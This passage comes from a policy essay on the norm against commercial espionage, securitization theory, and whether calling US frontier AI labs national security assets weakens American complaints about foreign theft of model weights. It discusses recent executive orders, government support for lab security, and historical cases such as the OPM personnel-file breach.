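None of this measures whether the 2015 pledge worked. The data include employees who stole to start their own businesses, as Ding did, and the study does not separate commercial from security motives. Separating them would be hard because 88% of the targeted industries make goods with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47% of all industries. The figures also apply poorly to AI. Revenue losses were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for longer. Frontier labs spend heavily on research and replace their models often, so the theft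 of one model would probably cost a lab less than 40% of its revenue.

### The case for American commercial spying

Baker believes the norm is dead and the United States should consider stealing commercial secrets itself. He points out that both parties have accepted tariffs and subsidies for strategic industries in response to China, which used such methods to build up its economy and army. Commercial espionage is the main Chinese method that Washington has not copied. The comparison has limits, because espionage, unlike a subsidy paid for with a government's own money, takes the property of a foreign company, which may be based in an allied country.

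Baker also argues that China has benefited from spying. In one survey he cites, half of known Chinese espionage incidents against the United States were aimed at commercial secrets and only 30% at military technology. China passes stolen technology to about two dozen universities, which patent it and distribute the patents to companies. This shows that China puts a lot of effort into commercial theft, but it is weak evidence of how much China gains. Kao and Tadepalli's export figures suggest that the gains may be smaller than Baker thinks.

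Baker points out that hardly anyone follows the American rule. People routinely accuse France and Israel of spying for their companies, and British law lists the country's economic well-being among the legitimate aims of intelligence. He goes too far when he writes that only the United States has renounced commercial espionage, since he also describes the Chinese and G20 pledges. British law is also compatible with the norm, which lets a government spy to inform its own economic policy. His point is stronger as a claim about what countries do, because the American counterintelligence center reported in 2018 that friendly countries hacked American firms for technology.

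He adds that the American rule has too many exceptions to earn the country any moral credit. He is right, but the exceptions also mean that the country gives up little by keeping the rule.

Baker calls the norm a "wasting asset" because it is worth less to the United States every year that other countries catch up in technology. In AI they have not caught up yet, and the United States has far more to lose from theft than it could gain. Lohn estimated in April that Chinese models tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. Chinese developers also let anyone download many of their models, so American spies would gain little by stealing them.

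Baker thinks the remaining obstacles are habits. Intelligence lawyers ask, as Tenet did, which companies to help. Baker attributes this to the institution's aversion to risk and sees no real basis for it in law. He also denies that the ban is part of the bargain with Europe over personal data. He argues that the European court wanted American law to state the legitimate aims of surveillance but never asked for a ban on commercial spying. If he is right, a president could drop the ban without risking American companies' access to European data.

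He proposes a cautious trial, limited to industries that China has already targeted for national security reasons. Participating companies would need security clearances, audited cybersecurity and limits on foreign investors. He expects most of them to be defence contractors.

### Whether anyone has renewed or dropped the pledge

Baker wrote in April 2025 that neither China nor the G20 had renewed their 2015 promises. That overlooks the parallel commitment China made to Australia in 2017, which CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) notes. His claim about the G20 is better supported. The Jakarta Post's *G20 needs to talk about economic espionage again* (2022) urged Indonesia to use its presidency to reaffirm the norm, but Indonesia left the subject off the agenda, as did India and Brazil during their presidencies. Priyandita and Hogeveen found that most governments in South Asia, Southeast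 Asia and Latin America do not consider the hacking of their innovative industries a major issue.

There is less evidence from 2025 and 2026. According to IISD's *G20 Leaders Push Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability for Inclusive Growth* (2025), the United States, which had drafted the norm, did not attend the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and was due to host the next one. No government appears to have formally withdrawn its promise. The Strategist's *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses* (2026) still treats the G20 commitment as standing, notes that G7 members have condemned commercial espionage, and says governments should make clear that stealing AI is no exception.

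China has never given assurances about its own spying like those American intelligence officials gave before the 2015 summit, but it has not claimed a right to steal for its companies either. It calls the accusations baseless and says it opposes all cyberattacks. Because China denies the thefts instead of defending them, its accusers only have to prove the facts, not argue about the rule.

### What a broken norm can still do

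Goldsmith and Williams inferred from China's conduct that the norm does not exist, but a country can still be held to a pledge it has broken. The pledge has also remained useful in ways that do not depend on Chinese compliance.

The norm helps somewhat with sanctions and indictments, though neither legally requires it. An executive order of 2015 and a law of 2022 let the president punish foreigners who profit from stolen trade secrets, and prosecutors can rely on ordinary criminal law. But American hackers break foreign laws too, so when the United States charges a Chinese officer with hacking, it needs to explain why its own officers do not deserve the same treatment. The norm lets it do so by distinguishing commercial espionage from spying for national security. Even with that justification, the government may choose not to act. In December 2018 the Treasury Secretary reportedly blocked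 sanctions over a hacking campaign because he feared they would harm trade talks with China.

The pledge has been more useful as a shared basis for allies' complaints. That same month, several governments accused China over the campaign, in which a group called APT10 had broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems. The UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* was the first time Britain had publicly blamed part of the Chinese government for hacking. It cited both China's 2015 promise to Britain and the G20 commitment, so Britain could object without adopting an American theory of espionage.

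Segal and Laskai wanted Washington to build on this. They argued that if many countries jointly accused China and then imposed sanctions, the dispute would look less like a quarrel between rivals and more like China's refusal to follow an accepted rule. A government would want the same support if Chinese hackers stole a model from its AI lab. That support is probably the most valuable thing it could lose by describing the lab as a security asset, because allies have no comparable promise to cite when one state spies on another's security assets.

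The norm also restrains the United States, since Baker would not need to argue for lifting the ban if American agencies were ignoring it. The ban gives foreign companies some protection from the NSA and keeps American companies from competing for the agency's help. Baker worries that intelligence officers who learn what commercial secrets are worth may be tempted to sell them, citing the Chinese army as an example. If his guess about its generals is right, commercial spying corrupted the army, which is a good reason for the United States to keep its ban whether or not China keeps its promise.

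## What securitization is and what it brings AI companies

The norm against commercial espionage can help a government win its allies' support after a theft, but it does little to protect a lab beforehand. People who want the state to protect AI labs usually appeal to national security instead. International relations scholars call this kind of appeal securitization, and their theory describes what it needs to succeed.

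### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They thought of security as something people do with words, much as saying "I promise" creates an obligation. A president who persuades the country that its survival is in danger gains more freedom to act than one who describes the same facts as an ordinary problem. *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter from E-IR, points out that the danger may still be real. Scholars who use the theory study how people came to agree on the danger and what their agreement allowed.

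A securitization starts when a speaker with enough standing to be heard says that something threatens the survival of a referent object, meaning whatever needs protection. Traditionally this was the state, but it can also be a culture, an ecosystem or humanity. The speaker then claims urgency, often by warning that action will soon be too late, and proposes an exceptional measure that normal politics would not permit, such as detention without trial. Finally, an audience, perhaps a parliament or the voters, has to agree. If it refuses, the speaker has made only what theorists call a securitizing move.

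It is less clear how far a government must then go. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which a shared belief in the threat makes possible "a call for urgent and exceptional measures". Under this definition, the audience must accept that such measures would be justified, but nobody needs to have taken them yet. In ordinary politics, officials must weigh a proposal against other priorities and defend it in public. A successful securitization takes politics "beyond the established rules of the game", a phrase that Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025) quotes from the theory's founders.

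*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) makes an almost complete securitizing move on behalf of the labs. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, wrote it for people who work in American defence and intelligence. His referent object is the United States. He fears that China will be first to build AI with human-level abilities, whether by theft or by its own work, and will gain "a strategic monopoly on global power". He sees the labs as the means of preventing this, so he wants officials to treat them as "strategic national assets". He argues that the matter is urgent because secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. The exceptional measures he proposes for the riskiest models include making the models and the methods for building them state secrets, and requiring security clearances for the staff.

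Arnold hoped this framing would attract defence-minded members of Congress who otherwise dislike regulation. So far the government has accepted his account of the threat more readily than his remedy. Donald Trump signed two directives on AI and security in June 2026. Both treat advanced AI as something adversaries want to steal, but neither makes commercial models state secrets, at least in its public text.

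The NSA has much more authority than a professor, but its public statement was milder and, by the theory's standard, a weak securitizing move. On 8 December 2026 the agency said that foreign intelligence services were targeting the labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It called what the labs were building "the most consequential technology of this era". But it did not say that the country's survival was at stake or that time was running out, and the only measure it announced was collaboration.

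According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the agency's statement appeared to respond to reports that it was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and had pressured labs into pausing their own work in the field. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down. If the reports are right, the agency took the exceptional measure in private and justified it publicly only after journalists found out.

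The original theory, in which a speaker persuades an audience, fits that sequence poorly. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) allows for a second route, in which officials start to handle an issue as a threat without first making a case to anyone. Much of what has happened to the labs seems to follow this route. For example, an intelligence agency that tests a model before release has made the model a security matter, even if no politician has given a speech about it.

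Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also coded 25 American texts on AI and security from officials, technical organisations and news outlets, and counted which ideas appeared together. Some texts described a threat from an identifiable enemy, and others described a risk, meaning conditions that could lead to harm. Regulation appeared alongside risk 66 times but alongside an adversary only once, whereas militarization appeared with an adversary 18 times. The sample is small, and the counts cannot show that the language caused the policies. Still, they suggest that calling AI a security issue does not determine what a government will do about it. Governments tend to discuss rules for the labs when they are worried about accidents and misuse, and ways to defend the labs when they are worried about China.

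### Praising a lab, designating its model and hiring it

People who say that the United States treats its AI labs as national security assets may mean that officials describe the labs this way, that the law gives the labs or their models a special status, or that the military uses the labs' products. Each of these can happen without the others.

Describing AI as a national security asset is the form of securitization that commits a government to the least. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wrote in December 2026 that cooperation between the labs and the government was essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security", according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The sentence gives the labs no rights or duties. It also treats commerce and security as one interest, which helps a speaker who wants support for both but makes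 it harder for a diplomat to separate them later.

The closest thing to a legal designation is in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on how good they are at cyber operations, which agencies measure with classified benchmarks. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive the model, and can help choose those partners.

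This designation applies to a model, not the company that made it, and its consequences are mild. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

Most of the rest of the order concerns using AI to defend computers. Agencies must strengthen military and civilian government networks. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of essential services can coordinate finding software flaws and releasing fixes. Prosecutors must prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Theft from the labs comes up only in the statement of policy, which includes protecting "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Even in an order about national security, the White House described what might be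 stolen as property. No later section creates a program to guard labs against spies.

Military work comes under a different document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days later. It instructs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to change their purchasing rules so they can quickly obtain the most advanced models from several suppliers. They already depend heavily on these suppliers. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the US government as one of the biggest customers for a technology it did not design and cannot replicate.

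A lab could refuse all military work and still make a covered frontier model. Another could sell the Pentagon a report-writing assistant that falls far below the threshold. Whether a lab supplies the military may matter to a rival who wants to justify spying, since an army's supplier is a more obvious target than a company that officials have merely praised.

### What the labs have been promised

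Most of the help on offer comes from one paragraph of the memorandum. Within 120 days (by early October 2026), defence, energy and intelligence officials had to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The table lists what labs can expect from this paragraph and other sources.

| Kind of help | Instrument and date | What it offers |
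|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Agencies may share what they know about attackers |
| Vetting | NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Agencies may help to screen staff; no promise of clearances |
| Counterintelligence | NSPM-11, 5 June 2026; NSA statement, 8 December 2026 | Joint practice attacks, technical support and collaboration against foreign spies |
| Research and buildings | NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Joint security research; better protection for data centres |
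| Funding | Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | A search for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding software flaws |
| Energy and construction | Executive order on data centre permits, 23 July 2025 | Easier federal permits for large data centres |
| Relief from regulation | Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | No authority in its frontier-model section for mandatory licences |

A lab cannot insist on much of this help. The memorandum lists help that the government "may" provide, the funding depends on Congress, and a closing clause says that the document creates no enforceable rights. The memorandum compares its technical support to the kind the government gives defence companies, but it does not make the labs part of the defence industry.

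Some of the help in the table also predates the Trump memorandum. A national security memorandum from the Biden administration told agencies to make sure that AI companies could get relevant counterintelligence information, as Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse* reported in 2024. The Trump memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum and replaced it with the new partnerships.

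At the House hearing in July, about six weeks after Trump signed the memorandum, former officials explained why they wanted more protection for the labs. H. R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser in his first term, said the campaign against terrorism after September 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers inside American firms. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought many U.S. states were badly equipped to deal with Chinese spying. Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, said foreign intelligence services now had a wider range of targets, especially private companies. Cilluffo concluded that counterintelligence needed rethinking because the government would no longer be the only holder of secrets worth stealing.

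AI still had no counterpart to the recent executive orders on quantum technology, which assigned the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies, according to Defense One. The NSA's December statement shows that some collaboration is now under way, but working with a few willing companies falls short of a framework that assigns responsibilities and sets priorities among agencies.

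### Which benefits need the label

A government can give threat intelligence to a company without calling the company a security asset, as the CIA did when it warned American firms about foreign spies in the 1990s. Lohn suggests that AI developers could exchange warnings with one another and with the government through the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as well as the NSA. The most sensitive intelligence can go only to people with clearances, but a few cleared employees in the security department could receive it without anyone announcing that the company was a national asset.

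Executive Order 14409 centers on early government access to new models, but even that arrangement began without the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously agreed to give their major new models to a civilian standards institute before and after public release.

Vetting is harder to justify, because people reasonably object when the state investigates private employees, but danger to the public can be a good enough reason. American port workers and laboratory scientists already go through federal background checks because of where they work or what they handle. An engineer with access to the full weights of a model that can find serious flaws in other people's software could fall under a similar rule.

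The link between energy and national security is looser still. Under the July 2025 order, a data centre project could qualify for easier permits on size alone. A government might want more data centres for jobs, research or tax revenue, and the power stations would serve all of these purposes equally well. A security argument may persuade a reluctant legislator, but companies can get the benefit without one. Relief from regulation is also largely independent of security. Executive Order 14409 opens with an economic argument, a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". National security comes later, as a reason for government agencies to act together.

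The national security label probably helps AI companies most with counterintelligence. The FBI can investigate the theft of any company's secrets, and it arrested Ding without having to treat Google as part of the national defence. But the bureau has far more companies to protect than agents, so it must choose which to protect first. An official who can say that a lab is vital to national security has a strong case for assigning it the next available team.

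However, agencies can be told what to prioritize without the public knowing. The June memorandum provides for a classified annex, and a president could use such an annex to make protecting particular labs a top priority. This would give those labs much of the practical protection without a public declaration that a foreign government could quote. But voters and competing companies would find the arrangement hard to check, and it wouldn't help in Congress, where members generally have to explain their votes for more counterintelligence money.

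The quantum orders suggest that strong language is neither enough nor always necessary to get counterintelligence support. Officials and executives have described AI as decisive for national power for years, yet quantum research got specific counterintelligence instructions first. The orders assigned particular jobs to particular agencies, which is more useful to a lab worried about spies than further statements about AI's importance.

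### Rules for pipelines, chemicals and germs

A government can also require companies to protect themselves. The United States does this in several industries, and the owners remain ordinary businesses.

In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast after a criminal gang attacked its computers. The Transportation Security Administration then ordered major pipeline operators to report attacks and appoint a cybersecurity coordinator. It later added technical requirements and extended its orders to railways. Lohn points out that these directives stayed in force under both the Biden and Trump administrations, which is unusual for rules that impose costs on business.

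Chemical plants came under a different scheme. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required plants with dangerous quantities of certain chemicals to report them. It sorted the plants by risk and required those in the high-risk tiers to write and follow a security plan. Congress let the program's authority expire in July 2023.

The rules for dangerous pathogens are the closest match for frontier models. A laboratory that keeps the Ebola virus or the bacteria that cause anthrax has to register with the federal government, restrict access and account for what it holds. The FBI checks each person before they can work with the material. These duties apply to universities and companies, whether or not they do any work for the army. Somebody could take a small sample out of the building unnoticed and make more of it, just as they could with a file of model weights. The comparison is weaker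 for deciding what to control. Officials can publish a list of pathogens that stays useful for years, but they would have to test each new model to learn what it can do.

Each of these schemes imposes duties on a company because of the harm that would follow if something went wrong, whether or not the company is an instrument of national power. All of them still use some security language. Officials justified the pipeline rules partly by the harm that an attack could do to national security, and the chemical program was a measure against terrorism.

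Lohn wants Congress to write specific cybersecurity requirements for AI developers because he thinks the existing laws in California and New York are too generic. He would exempt small firms by using California's thresholds, which are based on a company's computing budget or annual revenue of at least $500 million. If Congress does not act, he thinks CISA might be able to issue directives to AI companies, as the Transportation Security Administration does to pipeline operators, or at least require them to report break-ins.

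That fallback looks doubtful. The Transportation Security Administration has an express legal power to issue emergency security directives to transport companies. CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but its work with private firms is mostly voluntary. Lohn says only that the approach "may be possible", and he adds that layoffs have left CISA short of staff. A directive would achieve little if the agency had nobody to check whether a lab was following it.

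Lohn's other proposal depends on what the labs want from the public. The United States may give AI companies energy and water, financial guarantees for data centres, and relief from rules on construction, privacy and copyright. He argues that Congress should first demand assurances that the developers can protect the technology, because otherwise Americans would bear the burden while China took the benefits. The argument does not require claiming that the labs are part of the national defence.

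It is hard to decide what counts as an assurance. Any lab can promise security, but none can prove that a foreign intelligence service would fail to get in. Congress would have to settle for measures that an inspector can verify, such as limits on who can read the weights or regular test attacks by an outside team. If secure data centres take years to build, as Arnold says, a lab also cannot have one ready before it receives the permits and electricity for it. Support in stages, each dependent on completed security work, would probably be more realistic than a single condition at the start. A rich lab that needed no public help could still ignore the bargain, so conditional support cannot entirely replace mandatory rules.

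### The charge that security talk buys deregulation

Some critics believe that the language of national security mainly gains labs freedom from regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a government's decision to give up safety oversight because it believes that speed will keep it ahead of a rival. Abiri finds this reasoning among both companies and governments. In submissions to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in the same speech accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armies. In May 2025 the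 House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Supporters had warned that without the ban the country could lose to China.

Abiri accepts that competition with China matters but asks whether deregulation would help win it. It would help only if a lead gained through speed lasted, if regulation seriously slowed developers, and if the extra speed made the country safer on balance. He rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, according to figures he cites. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. And when every government removes its safeguards for fear of its rivals, all of them end up less safe, because an unregulated industry may release models that help people spread disinformation or make biological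 weapons, which would endanger the leading country as much as the others.

Abiri's evidence about the gap is weaker than it looks. Most AI tests have a maximum score, so two models will appear to converge as both approach it, even if one remains much better at the hardest tasks. Lohn estimated in 2026 that the lead was about half a year, which may be valuable if the leading model can find software weaknesses that the other cannot. How long a lead lasts also depends on how easily rivals can steal or distill the leading model. If capabilities spread quickly, that is a reason not to trade safety for speed, but also a reason to protect models better against theft and distillation. Abiri's position is compatible with better protection, since he accepts that AI raises real security problems and wants stronger rules to deal with them.

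The history of the June executive order only partly fits his account. The industry clearly had influence, as Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to a model. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the final order allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. But the May draft already contained the clause against mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, so the executives did not win it in that last round. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the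 agency that approves medicines.

Policy has also moved in the opposite direction from what we would expect if security talk mainly produced deregulation. In 2025 the administration cancelled its predecessor's rules and left the labs relatively free. It then became more worried about security, and Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the two June directives as a move to a more "custodial" stance. Competition with China is a reason to leave labs alone if officials mainly fear falling behind, but a reason to supervise them if officials fear that a model could be stolen or misused.

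### What a company cannot do alone

Arnold thinks labs need more regulation because they face foreign intelligence services, whereas some companies cite China to argue against rules. He compares labs to privately owned nuclear facilities. He would leave low-risk models alone. Developers of intermediate models would have to disclose safety tests and keep sensitive material secret. The most dangerous models would get near-military security, with government audits of data centres and continuous staff training. He presents the cost as a joint investment by the government and the labs.

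The case for such strict measures relies heavily on a report that the consultancy Gladstone AI published in April 2025 after unusual access to people in the field. Arnold quotes its description of the labs' security as "swiss cheese". The report described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and another that could reconstruct a small model's design from its hardware's electricity use. It also warned that Chinese-made components could provide a way in and were hard to replace. This suggests that an ordinary corporate security department would struggle, though the method used on the small model might not work on a frontier model. Arnold also claims that Chinese intelligence services probably already have access to important secrets, but this is an inference, and no public case confirms it for model weights.

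Labs have since spent a good deal on their own defence. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and that companies were paying former intelligence officers as much as $500,000. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Former officers know how foreign services recruit people and what a suspicious approach looks like. But a company still cannot intercept a foreign service's messages, search government records on a job applicant or arrest anybody, because those powers rightly belong to the state.

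Wealth also doesn't guarantee that a company will notice the problem. The chip maker Nvidia was one of the most valuable companies in the world, and few firms were more obviously important to national security. After suspicions of Chinese spying around Nvidia became public in November 2026, Deeks and Eichensehr (2026), in *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, urged Congress to find out whether other key companies were at risk and "oblivious to espionage".

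This reply to the critics makes a convincing case that the labs need state help, but a weaker one that they need to be called strategic assets. A state can share intelligence, vet staff and enforce security standards on the narrower ground that some models are worth stealing and dangerous in the wrong hands. Arnold's strongest measures would also have drawbacks. If the methods for building advanced models became state secrets, researchers could no longer discuss them freely, and outside experts would find it harder to discover that a model is unsafe.

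Labs that accept the government's protection may lose some control over their own products. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also cancel contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and exceptions can last no longer than a year. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, as summarised by Fudan University, links the ban on shut-offs to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Outside military contracts, the pressure is less visible. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked labs to pause work that might help to break encryption, partly for fear that China would steal the results, and had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compared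 this to "a secret regulatory regime". Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October Trump also put Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, in charge of a new AI task force. A lab that welcomed national security language because it seemed to promise freedom from regulation could therefore end up answering to the NSA under rules that its customers and competitors cannot read.

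## The argument that a national security asset is a legitimate target

A lab that accepts its government's protection may also give rival governments a better excuse for spying on it. States treat some organisations as legitimate targets, which means they expect foreign intelligence services to spy on them, even though the spying breaks the victim country's own law. Defence ministries and embassies are familiar examples. A government that calls its AI labs national security assets may be adding them to the list. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

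1. States accept that other states spy to protect their national security.
2. The norm against commercial espionage forbids stealing secrets only when the aim is to give companies a competitive advantage.
3. A government that calls its AI labs national security assets supplies evidence that foreign services spy on them for security reasons.
4. Therefore, that government can no longer use the norm to complain about the spying.

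American advocates of protecting the labs have come close to making this argument themselves. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, asked Congress to defend the labs in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee. He called the labs' capabilities "strategic national assets" and, in the same sentence, "prime targets for foreign intelligence services". But if foreign services spy on the labs because of their strategic importance, the spying starts to look like ordinary state espionage.

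### The theft of the personnel files

The best evidence that the United States accepts espionage for national security is how its officials reacted when they were the victims. In 2015 Americans learned that hackers had copied the background investigations of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. Such files cover applicants' relatives, debts and foreign contacts, so they could help a foreign intelligence service recruit American officials or expose American spies. US officials suspected China.

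Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, called the theft "honorable espionage work" and the files a "legitimate foreign intelligence target", according to The Hill's *Ex-CIA head*. He thought the shame belonged to the United States for failing to protect them. He said he would not have hesitated to take the Chinese equivalent if given the chance.

Hayden had retired by then, but current and recent officials said much the same. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did" in Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China ‘leading suspect’ in OPM breach*. He indicated that American agencies would have done the same. Robert Knake, who had just left the White House, where he directed cybersecurity policy, wrote in a passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Was China OPM Hack Fair Game?* that information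 on federal employees "is considered a legitimate target" under the emerging norms.

The government's response was also mild. Intelligence officials advised Congress against retaliating, according to Boing Boing's *After OPM hack, CIA pulls agents from Beijing for their safety* (2015), and Clapper told senators that the theft differed from stealing companies' secrets to help another country's industry. In January 2017 he told the Senate that the main response had been to warn people of the risks and strengthen defences, according to C4ISRNET (2017). "This was espionage, it was not an attack," he said, and he alluded to the proverb that people who live in glass houses shouldn't throw stones.

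During the same period, the United States responded to commercial theft by bringing criminal charges against five Chinese officers and preparing sanctions. It suspected the same country in both cases, so the type of secret probably explains much of the difference in response. American self-interest also explains some of it, because if Washington had punished China for copying personnel files, it would have had trouble defending its own agencies when they tried to do the same.

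Fox News quoted Hayden calling the Obama-Xi pledge of that September "an explicit Chinese acceptance of the American definition" of legitimate and illegitimate spying, though he doubted that it would change much. Burke similarly thinks that both presidents tacitly accepted that hacking for national security would continue. China says publicly that it opposes all cyberattacks, and some governments hold that any unauthorised entry into their networks is unlawful. These positions matter less here than American officials' own statements, because the argument concerns what the United States can complain about.

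Their tolerance covered collecting secrets, but not every use of them. C4ISRNET contrasts the personnel files, which nobody published, with the Democratic Party emails that appeared online during the 2016 election. Some people in the intelligence community saw the publication as a separate, hostile act. Similarly, American officials might tolerate a foreign service stealing a model to study it, but they would hardly tolerate the service then using the model to shut down a hospital.

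Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University, doubts in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) that they could dismiss even the theft. He observes that the personnel files held information about American capabilities, whereas model weights are a capability. He adds that the United States has already declared weights important to its security, in an export control rule that it issued under Biden and withdrew in May 2025. He therefore thinks the security label makes the theft harder to excuse, contrary to what the concession argument implies.

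He exaggerates when he writes that a state that loses the weights loses the capability. The lab still has its own copy, so the state loses only exclusive possession. That can be a serious loss, but losing weapons designs is serious for the same reason, and states have long spied on those. A secret's importance explains both why its theft angers the victim and why other states spy to get it. States haven't yet agreed on a rule that would make stealing weights unacceptable because of their importance.

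### Did American language give China an excuse?

The first premise is therefore sound, at least for the United States. The third has less support. The main evidence for it comes from Burke, who wrote in 2021 about technology in general. Burke argues that when the first Trump administration began to treat economic security as national security, it created "additional justifications within China for new commercial cyber espionage efforts". Once Washington says that its lead in a technology protects national security, Beijing can claim the same reason for stealing it.

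This is plausible, but Burke presents it as only one possible explanation for the pledge's decline. China may never have intended to comply for long, or Xi may have regarded the pledge as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Trump took office. Burke also quotes no Chinese official who justified a theft by citing American statements.

The timing suggests that American rhetoric mattered less than Burke implies. Dreyfuss and Lobel (2016), in *Economic Espionage as Reality or Rhetoric*, trace the same merging of economic and national security back to at least 2000, when an FBI counterintelligence official told Congress that "national security equals economic security". By 2012 the Defense Security Service was writing that national security depended on protecting American trade secrets and proprietary information. Yet China accepted the distinction between commercial and security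 espionage in 2015, after at least fifteen years of such statements.

China also had its own justification in its National Security Law of July 2015. Williams notes in *The ‘China, Inc.+’ Challenge to Cyberspace Norms* that the law's definition of security extends to "sustainable economic and social development" and even "other major national interests". More than a year earlier, Xi had listed eleven fields of national security, including the economy and science and technology. A Chinese official could have used the law's definition to describe the theft of an AI model as security work, even if no American had called an AI lab strategic.

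American statements would be more useful to China in persuading other governments. Few of them would accept Beijing's definition of national security just because Beijing uses it, but they would find it harder to reject if Washington used a similar one. A Chinese diplomat could quote an American president to an undecided ally and ask why the same reasoning should not apply to China.

### Why the label does not settle the thief's purpose

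A lab's importance to American security doesn't show that a particular thief wanted its model for security reasons. Suppose a government correctly calls its steel industry vital to national defence, and a foreign intelligence service steals a recipe for cheaper steel and gives it to a steelmaker in its own country. The theft is still commercial, and the 2015 pledge makes no exception for victims that matter to national security.

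The conclusion that a government "can no longer" complain is too strong. If a national security label were enough to defeat a complaint, the norm would have covered hardly any American companies by 2015. Dreyfuss and Lobel found that official warnings about economic espionage combined the language of national security with concern for medicines, farming technology, health services and even business deals, some of which have little obvious military value. Yet the United States obtained the pledge and later accused China of breaking it, and Britain cited China's promises when it condemned the APT10 hacking campaign in 2018.

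A weaker version of the argument still holds, in which the label is evidence about motive. Like a company's military contracts, the label makes it somewhat more believable that a state spying on the company has a security purpose. How much it adds depends on what the listener already knows. A small country that has never examined a lab's model may learn something when the American president calls the model vital to national security, but an ally that has tested it learns almost nothing, because it already knows why an intelligence service would want the model.

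A government can weaken its complaint more by saying the thief had a military purpose than by stressing the victim's importance. An article in Just Security about Chinese labs that copy American models argues for government action partly because the copied abilities could reach China's military through "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of combining civilian and military technology. This is a good reason to protect the models. But if American officials say that China took a model for its army, they are describing security espionage, which the norm allows. To invoke the norm, they need to show that the theft was meant to help a company profit.

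American criminal law almost reverses this. To prove economic espionage, the charge that failed against Ding, prosecutors must show that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would, as Dreyfuss and Lobel explain. Evidence that the weights were going to a foreign army would therefore help the thief's government answer a complaint under the norm, but it would also help American prosecutors convict the thief.

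A state can thus tolerate espionage as a practice and still punish the people who do it. Knake wrote that the United States should expect what China's hackers had done and also "be prepared to counter" it. Kurosaki notes that sanctions and indictments remain available whether or not a theft breaks international law. The harm from the concession is diplomatic, since an ally might agree that the United States may arrest a spy but see no reason to condemn the country that sent him.

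### Labs that nobody needs to label

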